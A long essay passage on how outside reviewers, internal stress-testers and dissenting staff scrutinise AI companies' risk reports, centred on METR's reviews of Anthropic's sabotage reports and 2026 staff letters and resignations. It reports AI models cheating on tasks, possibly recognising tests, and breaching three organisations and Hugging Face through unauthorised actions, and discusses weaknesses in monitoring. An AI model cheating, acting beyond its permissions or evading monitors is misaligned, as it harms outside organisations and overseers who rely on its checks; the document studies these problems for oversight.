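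Anthropic's policy sets a stricter standard for outside reviewers, one its own employees could not meet. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic ties to anyone there. They should also have incentives to be candid, so Anthropic would exclude, for example, a team whose revenue and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The policy requires this kind of review only for the most capable models, and only if the published report leaves out important information, although the trust can ask for a review at any time.

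Hubinger's phrase suggests the same limit. In many companies that use the term "lines of defence", the second line checks the work of the first and answers to management, while internal audit is a third line with direct access to the board. Anthropic's team has elements of both, because its feedback reaches the board but management still makes the decision.

Of the three, internal audit best describes the reviews, and licensed dissent best describes the people and their experiments. Devil's advocacy fits worst, because the team chose its subject, brings its own evidence and may agree. The label still matters, since a colleague who thinks of the team as people paid to object could discount its findings.

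### Nemeth's sincere advocate

The closest laboratory comparison is the devil's advocate in Nemeth's management experiment who was known to hold the view she was assigned to argue. She did no better than advocates who were pretending. Hubinger was likewise known to be worried before Anthropic gave him an official reason to say so. If the result carries over, the team has less influence in its official role than the same people would have had as ordinary colleagues who had become alarmed.

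There are several reasons to doubt that it carries over:

- Nemeth's advocate had only a script. The stress-testing team can show colleagues a model that still writes insecure code after safety training, and they can check it for themselves.
- Her script committed her to one side for all eight rounds. A team that sometimes endorses a report gives its readers a reason to pay attention when it does not.
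- The experimenter assigned her the role in front of the group, whereas Hubinger's recruits sought theirs. Nobody has tested whether listeners treat a volunteer for the role differently.
- She met the other participants once, as strangers. Anthropic's executives can learn over several years whether the team's warnings turn out to be right. Years of criticism could also wear out their patience, as happened to the Israeli unit.
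- Her listeners were equals who wrote down ideas. The team's most important readers are two executives with the power to release a model, and they have commercial reasons to prefer one answer.
- Nemeth counted solutions to a management problem. A reviewer of a risk report needs to find a mistake in it, and one correct objection may be worth more than twenty original thoughts.

The first two differences favour the team, and the fifth counts against it. Nobody in Nemeth's experiment lost anything by agreeing with the dissenter, so the experiment could not show how a critic fares when agreeing with her would delay a product.

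## Published reviews of AI risk reports, from inside and outside

Anthropic has published a series of risk reports since October 2025, and the nonprofit METR has published reviews of two of them and of one section of a third. Outsiders cannot watch Anthropic's executives consider the stress-testing team's criticism, but they can compare these documents to see what the critics objected to and, in many cases, how Anthropic responded.

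METR grades its objections as minor if they are very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, significant if they cast real doubt on a claim but leave the conclusion unchanged, and critical if they would probably change it. It has not graded any objection in these three reviews as critical.

### The pilot report

Anthropic wrote its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 for practice, because its policy did not yet require one for that model. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 made too many mistakes on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its actions during them, and probably had no dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

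METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's risk report on 20 August 2025, and soon afterwards a draft of the stress-testing team's review. It then spent two months asking Anthropic for more evidence. An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so METR must have dropped or merged more than half of its original objections as Anthropic revised the report or explained itself.

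METR's most useful discovery concerned the reasoning that models like Opus 4 write out before they answer. Anthropic's case relied partly on checking that reasoning for signs of bad intentions, which would be less reliable if training had penalised the model for revealing them. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

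Anthropic reported its own error, so the first answer was probably an honest mistake. Still, the episode shows that a company using a checklist can confirm only what the people filling it in know. In the final report, Anthropic conceded that training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and said it had moved away from the practice in two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

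METR kept its objection that Opus 4 might recognise tests. An alignment assessment puts a model in invented situations and looks for misbehaviour, which works only if the model behaves in them as it would in real ones. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations and behaves the same way in tests, researchers who run 200 tests should see about ten cases. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, they should see about one, and there is a 37% chance that they will see none.

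METR did not think a model's awareness that it was being tested was a serious danger with Opus 4, whose abilities were limited, but it thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule the problem out. Before METR had finished its review, Anthropic saw warning signs of such awareness in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic mentioned them in a footnote, although its conclusions did not cover those models.

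### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model shortly afterward. The report again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed, but METR marked itself "uncertain" about one of the four supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

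In its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way. Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour that METR considered mild, and METR reasoned that the assessment might also have missed more serious misbehaviour.

METR also said it would have been less confident in its final conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers can't have that evidence before a release, when their review could still stop it.

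The report's evidence was weakest on what the model could do. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, but the model had scored so well that most of the relevant tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and reported that none thought the model could become such a replacement within three months, even with better supporting software.

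That was the result after follow-up. At first, three of the 16 said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic messaged these five people directly to clarify what they had meant, then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic messaged only the five people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, but Anthropic didn't ask them, so the follow-up could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. It also put the five dissenters in conversation with the people who needed an answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries. If Anthropic had messaged all 16, or a random half of each side, it could have corrected misunderstandings without singling out the dissenters.

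Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 *Risk Report* to argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. METR reviewed the report's section on this risk in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), and this time it saw the survey questions.

The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would give the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

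METR also learned that one of the five staff members had never directly answered the key question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative. An accurate report would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

METR wrote that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a dangerous field of research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Someone who heard only that METR agreed would think better of the report's reasoning than METR did.

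### The Mythos Preview update and the August report

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed significant safety risks for this model, but said the same rigour would not be good enough for more capable ones.

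Three days later Anthropic corrected the update, partly to make clear that it had stress-tested only one key component of a monitoring system. It did not say who had spotted the problem.

The second Risk Report, published in August, gave some risks higher ratings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186 pages, the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also rose to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic expressed less confidence in it.

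Anthropic also raised its February rating for weapons risk from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that Anthropic had found its safety filters missing from the platforms where contractors chat with its models to provide training feedback. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to rud.is. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

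METR could hardly have caught this, because it had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even someone who had reviewed them might have missed it, because it is harder to notice what a report leaves out than to check whether its arguments are sound, especially if the people who wrote it didn't know about the missing information.

The August report also contained a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Claude shared one of his concerns about the alignment tests. Developers know what their tests will measure, so they may end up training models to do well on the tests without making them better behaved elsewhere. He thinks Anthropic dismissed this concern too easily.

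If Claude has a flaw that Anthropic has not detected, the same flaw may affect a review by Claude. Readers may also discount criticism from software, as the senior participants did in the experiment with Korean groups.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it had not and thinks it should next time.

### What the objections changed

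These are some of the main objections, with Anthropic's responses as far as the documents show them:

| Report | Objection | Raised by | Anthropic's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Training may have discouraged the model from revealing harmful reasoning | METR | Accepted it after investigating | Parts of the report and the training of newer models, but not the rating |
| Pilot | Opus 4 may recognise tests | METR | Noted warning signs in newer models | Not the rating; METR kept the objection |
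| Pilot | Unclear how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research | METR | Left unresolved in the final report | Not the rating |
| Pilot | Some of the framing | Stress-testing team | Largely agreed with both reviews, but did not endorse every concern | Not the rating |
| Opus 4.6 | Misaligned goals could come from stages of training the report had not considered | METR | Revised the report | METR dropped the objection; same rating |
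| Opus 4.6 | The alignment assessment may miss problems | METR | Left unresolved in the revised report | Not the rating |
| February 2026 | A missing survey response counted as a negative one | METR | METR expected a correction | Not the rating |
| February 2026 | The survey's answers were too coarse to show that risk was very low | METR | Shared other evidence privately | Not the rating; METR still called the published evidence inadequate |
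| August 2026 | Training may be aimed at the tests | Claude | Dismissed it, according to thezvi | The rating rose, but Anthropic cited cybersecurity incidents |

Anthropic did not publicly attribute a change in its rating to a reviewer in any of these cases. Its ratings changed after the arrival of a much more capable model, the discovery of the missing filters, and the cybersecurity incidents. Criticism had more effect on the reports' arguments and, in the pilot, on what Anthropic did. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting process and their work with both review teams had led them to revise their account of the threats substantially and had supported changes to training, including some meant to make the models' reasoning easier to monitor.

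Unchanged ratings do not show that the reviews failed. METR agreed each time that the risk was very low, and a good critic should not try to change a correct conclusion. METR was also willing to say when the evidence was inadequate, so its agreement is some evidence that the ratings were correct.

The reviews may also have had unseen effects. Staff who know that METR will read a report may leave out a weak claim before anyone objects to it. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows what Anthropic would have decided without the reviews. Anthropic could make this easier to judge by recording a provisional rating before sending a draft to the critics, then publishing that rating next to the final one.

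METR published two versions of both of its 2026 reviews, one covering Anthropic's report as it stood and another covering the revisions METR expected or had received. METR (2026) recommends reading the original version of its Opus 4.6 review. The updated version drops two significant and six minor objections, so comparing the two shows what Anthropic was willing to fix.

Timing limited what the reviews could change. Anthropic had already released both Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 when METR's formal reviews began. In the pilot, the company said it had used the reviewers' comments to clarify the existing situation, not to introduce new safeguards.

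The published record is also selective, because Anthropic decides what goes into its reports and could veto publication of METR's 2026 reviews. METR says the veto was mainly meant to protect sensitive information and that nobody removed any of its main conclusions. METR was also free to say publicly at any time that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. It wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions.

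### Inside and outside critics

Bowman says in his talk on the pilot that the stress-testing team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details, but both agreed with the conclusion. The team could see everything the authors saw, while METR depended on what Anthropic sent it. For example, METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

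METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing its pilot review, and found no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview would probably miss a subtle falsehood, though it might expose a crude one. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

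METR's question about training pressure is the best evidence that an outsider can catch what insiders have missed. When METR first questioned Anthropic's answer, the stress-testing team had already drafted a review, but Anthropic had not yet corrected the answer. The team may have raised the matter too, but Anthropic changed its answer in response to METR. METR had to ask Anthropic to confirm an assumption that an insider might take for granted because everyone she works with does.

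It is harder to say what the insiders caught that METR missed, because METR itemised its objections, while Anthropic's public summary of the pilot describes the internal team's only in general terms. METR received the internal reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February Risk Report as nonpublic material, so METR accounts for a larger share of the published criticism of those reports than of all the criticism they received.

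The two critics are most useful together when they hold different facts, as the members of a hidden-profile group do. METR brought its records of Opus 4.6 cheating, and Anthropic brought details of the model's training. METR removed or downgraded some objections after seeing private evidence. This probably made its review more accurate, but readers had to rely on METR's judgment because they could not see the evidence.

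METR sometimes became more worried as well. Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on hidden sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

### The cybersecurity evaluations of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had misconfigured some cybersecurity evaluations, which let models reach the real internet. The models breached three organisations, and the evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. That month, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI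 models.

The incident is a useful test of the critics because they had been examining the company's evaluations for almost a year. METR finished its review of the Opus 4.6 report in March, before the first of these runs, so at most it could have warned that something like this might happen.

Some of METR's advice was relevant to the risk that an evaluation might let a model reach real systems, though METR did not warn of that specifically. In the pilot review, METR said that Anthropic should put more effort into recording incidents if it wanted to use not having found any as evidence. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended testing the company's review processes and monitoring nearly all internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10%. If a company inspected a random tenth of its evaluation runs and three of them had gone wrong, it would have a 27%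 chance (1 − 0.9³) of inspecting at least one of the three.

METR's advice about monitoring concerned Claude Code, not these evaluations, so following it might have made no difference here. The closest published warning came from Anthropic itself, which in April disclosed errors in its evaluation and security processes but judged them tolerable for the model it was assessing.

One reason the critics did not get closer is that they mostly kept to the reports' subject, which was models undermining the company through misaligned actions. The Mythos Preview update explicitly excluded "honest mistakes". An evaluation that staff have set up wrongly does not fit neatly within that scope, even if the model then does something it shouldn't. In his comments on the August report, thezvi objects that Anthropic's list of threats is too narrow and cites the events at OpenAI as an example of what it leaves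 out.

He also disputes Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a badly behaved model. He points out that the company went months without noticing the faulty evaluations, and asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?"

Reviewers could avoid some of this by writing down what they think could go wrong before they read the company's report, then checking which of their concerns it covers. They might still miss a misconfigured test or contractors' chats without filters, but the company's list would no longer limit their search.

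### Evaluators inside the company

METR has also tried assessing risk directly, which is closer to dialectical inquiry than reviewing a company's case is. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could run without permission inside their developers' systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

During the same period, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. In its June progress report, METR (2026) said that the researcher had found weaknesses in the monitoring, but that they would be very hard for current models to exploit. This is a better test than a questionnaire, because the researcher could see directly how the software behaved.

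In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

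The pledges were less than four weeks old in early October, too recent to have produced much evidence. Their value will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish. An evaluator who can read evaluation logs might notice a test that reaches the real internet, while one who sees only finished reports would depend on the company to notice it. If the company can veto what evaluators publish, the public may hear only about the problems it is willing to disclose.

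Embedding an evaluator in a company for a long time has risks too. Staff might come to see her as a nuisance, as Israeli analysts saw their devil's advocate unit, or she might become too friendly with the people she is supposed to check. Rotating evaluators would make these problems less likely, but it would also remove people who have learned where to look for problems.

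## Unassigned dissent by AI company staff

Stress-testers and embedded evaluators criticise an AI company because they were asked to. Other employees have objected without being asked, by signing public letters, arguing with their managers or resigning. These objections are the closest the industry comes to authentic dissent, although one of the letters turned out to have the companies' support.

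### The 2024 resignations and letter

Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026).

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, six of them anonymously. They argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism, according to The Hill. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*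 reports that they also wanted protection from retaliation. These requests concerned the conditions for dissent and did not address how fast anyone should build AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next large letter was "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,134 employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that none could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research deliberately. The letter did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

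It is hard to call this open letter minority dissent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording. Anthropic and OpenAI then both endorsed the letter, in statements reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

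Even so, 267 of the signatories at launch, about 24%, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Six of the 13 signatories of the 2024 letter had done the same. The lower share might mean that speaking up had become safer, or only that the second letter was less critical of employers. Some people may have withheld their names to avoid attention from the public rather than from their managers.

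Some signatories added comments that went further than the letter. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was adding to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building systems smarter than people without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". But Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if governments did it badly, and signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

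Nate Soares of MIRI, who does not work for any of these companies, thought the letter still played down the danger. thezvi replies that it needed softer wording to get so many signatures. He is probably right, but that also means readers can infer little about a signer's beliefs from the signature.

Estimates quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signing rate at 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. Anthropic's rate may be higher because a larger share of its employees are worried, or because they found it easier to sign after their chief executive had.

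Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to growing concern among staff. But Altman had said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause, which is a more direct explanation for its pause. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. President Trump, whose government the letter addressed, has dismissed the need for a slowdown, according to NDTV.

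### Jacob Coxon's resignation

One of the July signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

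Coxon urged researchers at other companies to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said slowing the race might take agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances. He accepted that his resignation would not slow it, as Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

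Two colleagues who stayed then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who had signed the July letter as head of the stress-testing team, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour.

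Hubinger's statement is bleaker than anything in the published summaries of his team's reviews, and he made it in a post nobody asked him to write. It does not contradict the risk reports, which cover the danger from existing models.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to pace itself and Altman agreed. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how their statements added to the attention Coxon had attracted. The resignation may have affected when the two chief executives spoke and how strongly, but their positions predated it. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause, Amodei had signed the July letter, and Altman had already spoken of a need to slow down.

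### What leaving costs and what it buys

Coxon left weeks before a possible stock-market listing that Nolan says could value Anthropic at close to $2 trillion. Someone with mild doubts would be unlikely to resign then, so listeners had good reason to think his dissent was sincere. Resigning also showed the courage that Nemeth finds missing in role-players.

A resignation also reflects whether a person thinks staying is worthwhile. Hubinger seems to fear the same outcome as Coxon, yet he stayed. The two apparently disagree about whether someone inside the company can still make things better. Resignations are therefore a poor measure of how many employees are afraid.

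The drawback of resigning is that the dissenter is no longer in the group. In the experiments, dissenters could keep disagreeing until the end or hold up a unanimous decision. Suppose the hospital's head of pharmacy learns that other hospitals lost records and resigns from the committee in protest. The resignation might shock the remaining four into checking. If it doesn't, the committee consists of four people who all prefer the vendor, the kind of group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found most likely to read only what supports its choice.

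No experiment described here included a dissenter who walked out, so the size of this loss is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having a confederate make the same arguments in the first half of every discussion, then leave some discussions and stay to the end of others.

People often try to persuade their employer before they leave. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a deal with the Pentagon that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. NDTV reports that he won more than 250 employees' support for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, then resigned. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that those commitments are not binding. His colleagues had already heard his case in detail, so they lost less when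 he left than if he had said nothing.

### Who is left

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline may leave first, taking with them the complaints that might have reversed it. Even a small difference in departure rates can remove much of the dissent. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and 200 of them think it should not build its next model. Each year 20% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave, and one in ten of their replacements shares the doubt. About 131 doubters remain after three years and 104 after five. Opposition in a staff survey would fall by nearly half over the five years, although nobody had changed their mind.

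Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company. Leike, who also left OpenAI, signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Each move took worried people out of OpenAI's internal debates and into a competitor's.

Anthropic has had fewer public departures of this kind. The Greek outlet Reporter.gr, in *Anthropic researcher leaves over fears of "uncontrolled" artificial intelligence*, describes Coxon as one of the first Anthropic employees to leave over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, had left in February, warning that the world was in peril. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week that month.

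Anthropic still employs people who fear AI, and Marks wrote that its more senior employees are more concerned. But selection probably removes people who believe the company should not be building these systems at all, from the whole staff as well as the stress-testing team. The 16 employees Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.6 had all chosen to join and had not yet left, so the survey could not include anyone who had quit in alarm.

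### Channels for staying

A dissenter who wants to keep her job needs a safe way to object. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for reports about that officer. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. A company can change such promises whenever it revises its policy.

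California has put some of these protections into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or Senate Bill 53, took effect in January 2026 and added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. The section forbids developers of the most advanced models to silence or punish a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to report that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their directors and officers at least every quarter.

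The Act covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes Hubinger's team and excludes a pretraining researcher like Coxon. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists or to nonprofits such as METR.

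Coxon's complaint would not have suited a reporting channel in any case, because he objected to the race itself, and a company can take part in a race without breaking its own rules. Similarly, a hospital's hotline would help the head of pharmacy if the vendor had bribed the chair, but not if she thought the vendor was a bad choice.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had stayed at the company and argued their views. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Balesni and others wrote a proposal in August for companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people cannot read. Balesni shared it with colleagues and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact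 for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and had argued internally that METR needed more access.

OpenAI had been investigating a leak about the design of its models. It says the three AI safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. They deny sharing confidential information and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak believes he lost his job because he warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026).

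Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. California's law would matter if it covered the three and protected their internal warnings. They would then have to show that those warnings had contributed to their dismissals. If they did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The law would not protect their conversations with METR in the same way.

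The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. Staff who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on what employees may tell auditors. Anthropic has partly done this by telling staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators, except for certain categories such as the design of its models.

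### The companies' case for internal debate

OpenAI replied on 9 October that safety debates happen there every day, are often "spirited and highly critical", and are essential to making the right decisions. It also said that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and is finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, cites published research on monitoring models' reasoning but gives no example of a decision that an internal debate changed.

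The companies' better evidence is what their staff do in public. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter. Hubinger and Marks criticised the state of their field, and by implication their employer, to a very large audience, and Nolan describes both as still working at Anthropic. Coxon, who had no obvious reason to flatter the company, told the Wall Street Journal that its safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr.

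Open debate may let Anthropic's staff change how the company trains or tests a model, but not how fast it races. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic's leaders can give those reasons to any colleague who wants the company to slow down on its own, however good her other arguments are. This limit could explain why the debate seems healthy to the people who run the company but was not enough for Coxon.

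A company could offer stronger evidence by publishing each year how many concerns staff raised through formal channels and how many of them changed a decision. It could also report what share of the people who raised concerns had left a year later, compared with other staff. If 10% of employees normally leave in a year and 20% of those who raise concerns do, the company would need data on about 85 people who raised concerns to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single company might need several years to gather that much data.
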